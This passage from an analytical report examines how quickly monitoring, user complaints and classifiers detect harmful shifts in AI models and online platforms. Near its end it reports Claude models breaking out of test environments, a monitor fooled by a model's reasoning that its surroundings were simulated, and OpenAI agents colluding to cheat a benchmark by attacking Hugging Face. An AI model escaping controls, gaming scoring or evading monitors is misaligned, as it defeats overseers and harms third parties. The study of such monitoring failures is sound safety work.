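A compromise is to collect a few true labels and have a model label the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, with one true label and 15 unlabeled cases at each step. In one test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its true average error passed the limit at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at step 530, 250 steps late. Adding the model's labels brought it forward by only about 30 steps, to around step 500.

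In a test on images, the error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 760, and using true labels alone raised one at around step 800. A method that used no true labels after release never raised one. In the language test, the alarm came earlier with a better labeling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model.

Part of the delay arises because Zhang and colleagues set their limit on the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record dilutes a sudden failure. After 200 good steps, the average took 80 more steps to pass the limit. After 2,000 good steps, an equally severe failure would take about 800. This average suits a company that wants to know whether a model has become persistently worse, but it is a poor way to detect a shock.

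### Review queues

If a flag cannot trigger any action by itself, the alert comes only when a person reads it, so time in the review queue is part of the detection delay. If the flag has already triggered an automatic restriction, time in the queue affects only what happens after that restriction.

Queues lengthen suddenly as they approach capacity. Consider a simple model in which cases arrive at random, the time needed to review them also varies at random, and the team works like a single fast reviewer. The mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

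mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

as long as arrivals stay below capacity. With a capacity of 100 cases an hour, the mean time is three minutes at 80 arrivals an hour and a full hour at 99. About a quarter more work makes the process 20 times slower.

At 150 arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing by 50 cases an hour. After eight hours it contains 400 cases, and a new one waits about four hours. If arrivals then return to 80, the team can clear only 20 old cases an hour, so the backlog lasts another 20 hours. Reports about a different problem that begins the next morning will join the same queue.

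The same shock can shorten the delay of one signal and lengthen the delay of another. The service in the earlier example would normally send this team 80 cases an hour, because it flags 1 in 1,000 of its 80,000 hourly conversations. A twentyfold rise in flags would raise that to 1,600. The CUSUM alarm would go off within about 15 seconds, but the review of individual conversations would fall further behind every hour.

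Reviewers can shorten the delay for the most urgent cases by taking them first. If 10 of the 150 hourly cases are urgent, and reviewers interrupt other work for them, the mean time for an urgent case is 1/(100 − 10) hours, or 40 seconds. But this depends on identifying the urgent cases correctly, which a classifier may do badly when the traffic differs from what its developers tuned it on. Lowering a platform's thresholds during the crisis also adds cases to the queue.

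### Which shocks speed detection up

A shock speeds up detection when it is large and sudden, affects a stream that someone monitors separately, and produces evidence that does not depend on labels that arrive late. If people have to review the evidence, they also need spare capacity or a reliable way to find the urgent cases. A serious failure spread thinly across a large service may have none of these advantages.

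Suddenness alone can shorten the delay considerably. In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), which simulated wireless interference, the detector found an abrupt step within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to find a gradual rise. When only the network load changed, the detector missed the change in about a quarter of the runs.

This creates a difficulty for early warning, because the gradual changes that leave time for a signal beforehand are also the slowest to detect.

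The delay formula can't give a negative D, because the evidence it counts starts to accumulate at the onset and the theory treats any earlier alarm as false. Itkin calculated that even a detector with the correct label for every token would need about one token to detect an onset. Better classifiers, shorter windows and faster reviewers can bring D closer to zero, but D becomes negative only if the signal registers a precursor.

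*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) shows that fast detection can fail to provide advance warning. The researchers deliberately damaged a small language model during training, for example by repeating its training data, and monitored a measure of its internal activity. The alarm went off within 10 to 60 training steps every time, but too late to give useful warning of the damage. A conventional monitor that checked for change in only one direction missed the effect of the repeated data. The original preregistered procedure also raised false alarms on healthy versions of the model in all three tests.

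## User reports after faulty model updates

User reports nearly always lag the behavior, but they can arrive before the company's own measures show a problem, because those measures may not cover what went wrong.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, which examined Microsoft's incident records, found that users often identified the incidents in which a model produced invalid output. The generative AI services had about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 in other services. In the generative AI services, 6.6% of human reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of monitor alerts. In other services, monitors had a slightly lower false alarm rate than people. The human reports came from engineers as well as customers and included only those that had become incident tickets, so the false alarm rate among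 raw complaints is probably much higher.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew before the release.

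The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI examined their ratings and usage. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' vague unease and released the update.

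The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

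OpenAI does not date the first complaint, so these dates show only that detection took at most about three days. The first remedy followed within a day of the company's conclusion. Public complaints and the other evidence from real use therefore lagged the behavior but revealed a problem that the offline evaluations had missed altogether. How much the complaints contributed is uncertain, since OpenAI was also watching its own data.

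Only the testers' unease correctly suggested a problem before the release. Testers always try a model before its release, so this was not a timing reversal. The unease was also hard to act on. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and without that figure nobody can say how strong a warning it was.

### When users like the fault

The A/B tests also came before the full release, but their results pointed in the wrong direction. Waiting solves the problem when a signal is merely late, but not when people like the fault, because more approving ratings come in and the company becomes more confident in a mistaken conclusion.

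The ratings may also have helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. It believes the combined changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests were not a fully independent check, because they measured users' approval, which had already influenced the model's behavior.

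In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with Claude. They used a classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution fantasy or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Among more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

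The ratings depended on whether people recognized the harm. Approval was above average for conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average for those with signs that the user had acted against their own values. Users in the second group often expressed regret. The sample includes only people who chose to rate a conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same people would have rated a better answer. But the results fit the GPT-4o episode, in which trial users liked a model that the public then complained about.

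Ratings and complaints can diverge because they measure different things. Suppose 100,000 users rate a chatbot before and after an update. Approval rises from 80% to 83%, while written complaints about flattery rise from 20 to 400. A company that tracks only average approval will see an improvement and miss the twentyfold increase in complaints about a specific fault.

### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

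Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that users disliked, though their complaints took weeks to stand out. The first bug appeared on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 25, a faulty configuration caused some models to insert stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. A third change, on August 25 or 26, exposed a compiler bug that could make a model skip the most probable next token.

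Some users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Negative reports spiked the same day, but the company did not immediately connect them to the change. The share of requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

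Hypothetical complaint rates show why the early reports were easy to miss. Suppose users complain about 1 in 1,000 normal requests and 10 in 1,000 misrouted ones. The overall complaint rate then rises from 1 to about 1.07 per 1,000 when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and to 2.44 when 16% are. By the delay formula, detection takes about 1/290 as many requests at 16% as at 0.8%, though the formula exaggerates such differences.

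This is close to the comparison that D requires, because it involves the same signal and the same kind of fault, first at a low level and then at a high one. Complaints took roughly three weeks to prompt an investigation of the faint fault, but they rose on the same day that the fault grew. The two later bugs weaken the comparison because they had begun only days before and must have contributed to the spike. Even if the traffic change caused the whole spike, the delay only shrank, and complaints did not rise before the fault grew. This was also not a shock in the full sense, because worse answers are less serious than dangerous ones.

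The misrouting also affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people had a very bad experience while others noticed nothing, so Anthropic received contradictory reports.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an error mid-task may not change the final score. The evaluations were noisy, and the symptoms varied between platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Afterwards, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A test that bypasses the production routing can't detect a routing error.

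Public confirmation came later still. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience the following spring with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which the table compares with the 2025 bugs.

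| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, reaching all of Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 | 30 to 42 days |
| Stray characters in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Likeliest token overlooked | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | 9 to 18 days |
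| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Strict limit on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 days |

Before users noticed the first of the 2026 changes, Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much faster answers, which the company considered worthwhile. Users disagreed, and many stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Their complaints corrected the company's judgment of how much a known loss mattered.

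The second change failed in a way Anthropic did not expect. It was supposed to make Claude Code clear its old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made it do this on every later turn, so it lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one running only inside the company, made it harder for engineers to reproduce. The affected version was the one customers used, and Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

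Anthropic tested the third change internally for weeks and found no problem. The change was an instruction that included a 25-word limit on text between uses of software tools. While investigating the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction four days after releasing it. User reports had prompted better internal measurement, which found the fault more quickly than vague complaints could have.

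For the first change, the response delay was much longer than the detection delay. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, within days of the change, but did not reverse it until April 7. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency, and acknowledges that the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, as they had been the previous August.

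The most useful reports were specific. Anthropic credits the people who used its feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. An engineer can investigate a session in which Claude repeats a step it has just finished, while a report that "Claude has become worse" only adds to the number of complaints.

### What a spike looks like

In both of its investigations, Anthropic first had to distinguish a fault from normal variation, which requires a baseline. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, an internet performance analysis company, of 3.72 million problem reports that Americans submitted to the public website Downdetector between January 1, 2025 and April 16, 2026. The reports concerned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms. On average, each service received about 1,300 reports a day. On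 December 2, 2025, ChatGPT alone received about 68,000.

Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The results depended heavily on that median. The four AI services had six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so it exceeded the threshold on 43% of the days in that quarter.

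Claude's median was low partly because it covered early 2025, when people submitted almost no reports about Claude. Reports began to arrive steadily in mid-July as more people adopted it. User growth, as well as disruption, therefore pushed reports above the threshold. Ookla also calculated the median over the whole period, which makes sense in a historical study, but nobody watching the reports in August 2025 could have known that median.

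This growth may help explain why Anthropic hesitated that month. Ordinary reports had begun to rise about three weeks before the first bug, so a few more complaints in early August could easily have come from having more users. Dividing complaints by usage would remove that effect, but it would not correct for a change in who uses the product, since professional programmers may notice and report different problems than casual users do.

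Downdetector measures outages, not harmful behavior. Reports about Claude nearly tripled between February and March 2026, the month two of the Claude Code faults began, but Nolan notes that the company also had a series of outages as usage surged. The totals don't show how many reports came from the faults and how many from the outages. They would be even less useful for detecting sycophancy, because someone who receives a flattering answer has no reason to report that the service is down.

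### Grok in July 2025

Conditions for user reports are best with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it replies publicly on the social network X, where anyone can see a bad answer and share it.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a code update gave Grok outdated instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Over the next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says it noticed bad responses on the morning of July 8 and immediately began investigating. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

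*groks instructies*, an unofficial repost of xAI's full statement, gives the shutdown time as 3:13 p.m. Pacific, which is consistent with the 16 hours. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, the detection delay was 7 to 13 hours and the response delay was 3 to 9 hours. Both delays were much shorter than in the Claude cases, though 16 hours is a long time for a bot to publish hate speech.

It isn't clear whether users or employees noticed first. The reposted statement says that technical staff monitor Grok and that user feedback helps them considerably. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a July 8 message from Grok's account, which says that xAI acted after "being made aware" of the posts and credits X's users with helping it identify problems quickly. The message also says that xAI had since acted to block hate speech before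 Grok posts it, which suggests that any earlier filter was inadequate.

One report may have come before the fault. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reports that the technology site Gizmodo described strange behavior on Sunday, July 6, after an update that Friday. In one reply, Grok repeated a conspiracy theory about Jewish executives in Hollywood. Gizmodo's report led the fault by about a day or more if the fault began with xAI's code update on Monday night, but it lagged if the fault is antisemitic replies in general, because one had already appeared.

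The cause of the later posts is also disputed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) connects them to a different change over the holiday weekend, when xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If that change contributed, the fault began before the date xAI gives, and the Sunday report may have lagged it. If xAI is right, the Sunday reply was a smaller instance of the same behavior, but it came from different instructions, so it was not an early stage of the same fault.

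User reports had lagged an earlier, milder problem with Grok. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer said the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out. If user reports did lead in July, then, their usual timing was reversed. But the case for a reversal depends on a disputed onset and on whether people could tell, that Sunday, that one offensive reply was the start of something larger.

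Other complaints from that week are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that users thought Grok's answers had shifted to the right, and a programmer it interviewed attributed this to a change in the system prompt on Monday. Complaints about political bias alone would not have led anyone to expect Grok to praise Hitler.

### When user reports fail

User reports can reveal a fault that a company's evaluations missed, but in these episodes they came after the behavior had begun, with the possible exception of Grok. Users may also not report a fault at all.

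Some behavior has few witnesses. Misrouting that affects 0.8% of requests produces few complaints. A dangerous answer in a private conversation may be seen only by the user, who may have wanted that answer. Even public events can go unreported. Facebook received no user reports during the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks. Witnesses also need enough expertise to notice a problem. Nolan quotes the security executive Dave Kennedy, who warned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws in Claude's code.

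Pleased users are a harder problem because adding more of them doesn't help. Most of the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who adopted false beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. They saw no reason to complain, so a more convenient feedback button would mainly have collected more approval.

Finally, the harm may not be visible in a single conversation. Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for salaries 5% lower than those it suggests to equally qualified men. Each answer looks reasonable and no user can see the others, so the bias appears only when someone compares many conversations. In other cases, the harm happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues note that because they examined each conversation separately, they often could not tell whether someone had acted on Claude's advice.

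## Automated classifiers in content moderation crises

Automated classifiers don't need a user to report content, so they should do well where user reports fail, such as on a broadcast with ten viewers or a post whose readers all approve of it. They are weak on unfamiliar material, which a rare event is likely to produce.

The best-documented cases are mass shootings that the attackers broadcast live. Platforms' software has been much better at finding copies of these broadcasts than at recognizing the originals.

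### Why copies are easier to find than the original

A classifier for violent video relies on patterns from its training examples. If almost none of those examples resemble a new video, the classifier may give it a low score even though any person would recognize what it shows.

Finding a copy doesn't require this judgment. Software can calculate a hash of the original, a short string of characters that works as the file's fingerprint, and compare every new upload with it. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, explains that hashes can also identify files that look similar without being identical. Platforms can block matching copies before anyone sees them. But hashing can't help detect the first broadcast, because someone has to identify the original before software can look for copies.

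If the behavior is defined as uploading a copy, the match occurs at upload and D is about zero. The match still leads the harm, which is people watching the copy. Matching has the same timing for old terrorist propaganda on an ordinary day, so its success in a crisis is not a timing reversal.

### Christchurch, 2019

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. The video lasted 17 minutes, according to SBS News' *No one reported massacre video*. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended.

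That report did not get urgent attention either. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Facebook executive Rosen explained that the company prioritized reports about live videos, and reports about recently ended videos only if they mentioned suicide. The first report gave another reason, so it went through a slower procedure.

Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, at least 95% of them after the broadcast ended. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

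The video never triggered Facebook's automatic detection. Rosen gave two reasons. A classifier needs many thousands of training examples, and footage of this kind is rare. The footage also resembles livestreams of shooting games, which are common and harmless. If the software flagged thousands of these streams, reviewers could overlook a real attack among them.

A hypothetical example shows how serious the second problem is. Suppose people start two million live broadcasts a day, and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes 2,000 false alarms a day, or 730,000 in a year with perhaps one real attack. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time, so it could have reviewed 2,000 more videos a day. Keeping the reviewers alert would have been harder, since nearly all of them would have gone years without seeing a correct flag.

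More training data helps address the first reason but may not help much with the second. Each attack adds a few examples, while the games also become more realistic. Facebook's parent company told Ofcom that it had since updated its automatic detection and shortened the average time the software takes to find a violation in a live video.

Some people suggested a broadcast delay, as on live television, so that software or staff could stop a video before the audience saw it. A flag raised during the broadcast could then lead the viewing instead of lagging it. But nothing flagged the Christchurch video during its broadcast. Rosen also objected that a delay would postpone viewers' reports and slow any call to the emergency services.

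Facebook did far better with the copies. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million at upload and removed about 300,000 after people posted them. That is about 17 copies a second, and Facebook stopped four out of five before anyone could watch. The true share blocked at upload was probably lower, because these totals leave out copies that Facebook had not found by then.

The 300,000 copies got through because they no longer matched the fingerprints closely enough. Some users added watermarks or edited the video to evade detection. Others changed it unintentionally, for instance by filming a television screen with a phone. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began to match the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture changed. As with the original video, the software could miss each new version until someone identified it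 and added its fingerprint.

Facebook's automated signals therefore had very different delays during the same shock. The classifier in effect never detected the original video. Automated systems detected exact copies almost immediately, but only because people had already identified the video.

### Buffalo, 2022

On May 14, 2022, an attacker who had copied the Christchurch gunman's methods killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He broadcast the attack on the streaming service Twitch, which ended the broadcast less than two minutes after the shooting began. At most 28 people watched any of it live.

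This was much faster than in Christchurch, but how much faster depends on when the count begins. The Buffalo stream ran for up to 25 minutes, with the violence only at the end. Measured from the start of the broadcast, Twitch took longer to act than the entire Christchurch video lasted. The start of the shooting is a fairer starting point, since the stream may not have broken any rules before then. For the attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, Segarra (2019), in *Twitch Hosted a Livestream of the German Synagogue Shooting for 35 Minutes*, counted the whole period that the video was up. Those 35 minutes therefore can't be compared directly with the two minutes for Buffalo, which are counted from the start of the shooting.

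It is also unclear whether a classifier caught the stream. Twitch uses automatic detection, round-the-clock reviewers and urgent handling of user reports. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) covered the attack, Twitch had not said which of these methods caught the stream. An expert at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the newspaper that another viewer had probably reported it. If so, the Buffalo case is evidence for fast user reports rather than for better software.

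Twitch resolves 80% of user reports in under ten minutes, according to motoring.co.za's *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter’s stream in under 2 minutes*. It removed the Buffalo stream less than two minutes after the first shots. The comparison is rough because the ten minutes start with a user's report, so the Buffalo response was even faster when measured the same way. Twitch may have acted faster because a shooting is unmistakable and the company treats it as urgent. But many ordinary reports may also take less than two minutes, and one case can't show whether the shock made the difference.

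Even this response was too slow to prevent copies. Somebody, probably one of the few viewers, recorded the stream. BTPM (2022), a public broadcaster in western New York, reported that one copy on the video site Streamable received more than three million views before the site removed it.

The large platforms had meanwhile improved at sharing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, runs a hash database that members can use to find the same material on their own services. It also has a crisis protocol for alerting members and collecting new hashes. According to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), the protocol began at 4:52 p.m. on the day of the Buffalo attack, roughly two hours after the shooting, and ended at 6:31 p.m. the next day. In that time members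 added hashes of about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos.

Smaller sites often weren't GIFCT members, so the database didn't reach them, and people on large platforms posted links to videos that those sites hosted. GIFCT could not yet share hashes of web addresses, so a member could block the video while its users shared a link to it. Five days after the attack, the organization Tech Against Terrorism had found 105 unique copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms.

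It is hard to tell how much the industry's response mattered. Later in 2022, a gunman in Memphis also broadcast part of his attack, and GIFCT activated the same protocol. The Memphis footage spread much less than the Buffalo video. Ofcom concluded that the response had very little to do with the difference and that a small group of committed supporters had helped the Buffalo video spread. A low number of copies is therefore weak evidence that classifiers worked well.

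### The Buffalo attacker's earlier writings

The Buffalo attack did have written precursors. In November 2021, the attacker wrote on 4chan that an attack like the one in Christchurch would happen again soon. He also kept a 673-page diary on a private Discord server. About 30 minutes before the attack, he sent invitations to the server, and 15 people clicked on them.

Discord received no reports about him or his server before the attack. The diary came first, but it was not an oversight signal, because nobody responsible for the platform had seen it. The case meets the first premise of the earlier argument for a reversal but not the second.

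A classifier that scanned private servers might have flagged the diary months earlier. Ofcom notes that platforms often do not run automated moderation in spaces they consider private, even when many people can enter them. Extending classifiers to such spaces would reveal more writing like this, but it would considerably reduce privacy and produce false alarms about people who write about violence and never commit any. The 15 people who opened the invitation had a clearer warning than any software had, but they had at most half an hour to act on it.

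### Attacks from 2023 to 2026

GIFCT's protocol can't be activated much before a video starts to spread, because people have usually begun copying the video by the time the conditions for activation are met. In 2022, the protocol's highest level required an attack and footage by the attacker or an accomplice that showed murder or attempted murder. The footage also had to be on a member platform or so widely available online that its spread was inevitable.

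Platforms can get an earlier signal from GIFCT, which starts talking to its members when it learns of offline violence, before it knows whether there is any footage. This warning can reach platforms before copies of any footage spread. By June 2022, GIFCT had contacted members about more than 270 attacks and activated the protocol for three of them, or about one in 90. That ratio is acceptable when GIFCT is only asking staff to be ready, but it would be intolerable if each warning led to the removal of people's posts.

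The number of distinct versions to match also varies greatly. GIFCT (2023) counted one distinct video for an activation in April 2023. In the fall of 2026, it published notices on three attacks, each titled *Incident Response* (2026). According to the notices on Banga, in the Philippines, and Rome, the Banga activation ended at 2:32 p.m. on September 21, and the next one, for Rome, began 39 minutes later. A month after that, according to the notice on Kuching, Malaysia, members had to handle about 20 times as many distinct items as for Rome.

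| Activation | Time the protocol was active | Visually distinct items added |
|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 26 hours | about 870 |
| April 2023 | 16 hours | 1 |
| Rome, September 2026 | 23 hours | about 42 |
| Kuching, October 2026 | 31 hours | about 826 |

These counts measure how many versions people made, not how many people saw them. They matter for detection because each new version is one more that the software might miss. A platform that planned its staffing around Rome would have been badly unprepared for Kuching.

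The notices give the date the protocol was activated, but the one on Kuching doesn't give the time of the attack or of any platform's first detection, so nobody can calculate D from it. After seven years of work on these crises, the public timings for Christchurch are still better than those for the Kuching attack in October 2026.

### Lower thresholds after October 7, 2023

Platforms can also change how their classifiers work during a crisis. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, people posted an exceptional amount of violent footage on Facebook and Instagram. In response, Meta, which owns both platforms, lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove a post. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language, under Meta's rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment.

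Lowering a classifier's threshold lets the software act alone on posts that would otherwise wait for a reviewer or a user report. This shortens the delay for violations that the software scored as less certain, although it scores posts no earlier than before. The software also removes more posts that break no rule.

Suppose people upload a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. At a high threshold, the classifier removes 70% of the violations and 0.1% of the innocent posts. Lowering the threshold raises those rates to 90% and 1%. People find the remaining violations after six hours on average.

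| Threshold | Violations removed at once | Innocent posts removed | Share of automatic removals that are mistaken | Average delay per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 990 | 12% | 1.8 hours |
| Low | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% | 36 minutes |

The lower threshold cuts the average delay by two-thirds. It also removes more than four additional innocent posts for every additional violation, and most of the posts it removes are now innocent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the posts. A platform might accept the tradeoff for a few hours while an attacker's video is spreading, but reject it for news footage from a war.

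War also makes the trade-off worse than testing on routine traffic would suggest, because more people post graphic footage to report or condemn what is happening, and such posts look like violations. The 1% in the example would then rise even without another change to the threshold.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, examined one such post. In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Gaza's largest hospital. The caption condemned the attack. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision found that Meta's software had wrongly removed the video. The user appealed, but the software rejected the appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Meta restored the video, with a warning screen, only after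 the Board selected the case.

An appeal should catch the classifier's mistakes, but here Meta used a classifier's score to decide the appeal too. A similar classifier tends to repeat the first one's error. When a crisis overloads reviewers, an automatic rejection also hides the problem, because no person learns that the user complained.

The case is weaker evidence against the lower threshold itself. If the classifier was confident enough to reject an appeal, it might have removed the video at the old threshold too. The Oversight Board says only that the lower threshold may have made the problem worse, and puts more emphasis on the lack of human review. The Board overturned Meta's original removal in both cases it decided, this one and another about a video of Hamas taking an Israeli woman hostage. Two selected cases can't show how common such errors were, though the Board considered both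 typical of the appeals it was receiving from the region.

The hostage video also shows that the rules can change during a shock. Meta first removed all footage that showed identifiable victims at the moment of the attack. Around October 20 it began to allow hostage footage that condemned the attack or reported on it, but only from certain accounts, and on November 16 it extended this to all accounts. A classifier trained on the October decisions would have kept removing posts that the new rules allowed.

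When Meta's staff decided that a video broke its rules, its software automatically removed matching copies. A wrong decision could therefore remove all of them, and under Meta's usual penalties, users who had posted several could have lost their accounts. To limit the damage from mistakes, Meta withheld those penalties for these removals, so users kept their accounts but still lost the posts.

Emergency settings can also outlast the emergency. Meta had not restored its old thresholds by December 11, more than nine weeks after the attack. The Oversight Board noted that the situation in Gaza had changed since October 7, because terrorists were no longer using social media to broadcast their atrocities. By then, a threshold that Meta had lowered to catch those broadcasts was removing a different kind of footage.

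Platforms had faced a related problem in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to send reviewers home and rely more on automation. A drop in available reviewers, as in 2020, or a rise in posts, as in 2023, can overload a review queue and push a company toward letting classifiers decide alone.

### Monitors for AI agents

An AI company faces the same choice between acting on a classifier's flag at once and checking later. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed samples of its model evaluations after they had run, although it watched some high-risk ones live, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, the company built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks any action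 it flags before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The alert still lags the model's attempt, but it comes before the action can cause damage.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had rerun several monitors on the records of three of these incidents. The new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, which is encouraging for the next incident of the same kind. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, with this behavior in mind, so their success is more like Facebook catching copies of the Christchurch video than like catching the original.

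The older monitors are a better test of how software handles something new, and their results were mixed. The classifiers that stop Claude's users from carrying out cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents. They also flagged many steps before the models had reached the public internet, so they led the break-ins in timing. But they flag any offensive security work, and in these tests the exercise instructions triggered them, so the early flags couldn't show which exercises would go wrong. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during security tests because they flag so much.

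Another classifier checks what Claude does when it works on its own as a programming agent. It would have stopped two of the incidents and mostly failed on the third. Anthropic suspects that the third looked too much like a normal exercise. Facebook had the same difficulty with shooting games.

The offline monitor, which reads records afterwards, would have caught two incidents and probably missed the most serious one. In that incident, it flagged almost none of the model's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor classified the actions on that basis. It flagged far more of the same actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Including a model's reasoning can therefore make a monitor detect less, and a company could guard against this by running the monitor both with the reasoning and without it.

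The offline monitor caught two incidents, and it probably would have missed one of them if the model had not noticed and described the harm. The model described the harm only after it had occurred, so even an instant review of the flag would have come too late to prevent it.

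## Early alerts that did not stop the harm

Early warnings do not always prevent harm. In 2026, OpenAI employees noticed AI agents evading their restrictions more than six weeks before such agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations suggested possible violence, and about eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In both cases, people at OpenAI examined a warning and decided against a stronger response.

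### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to keep the models off the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and shared their ideas on an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

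The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

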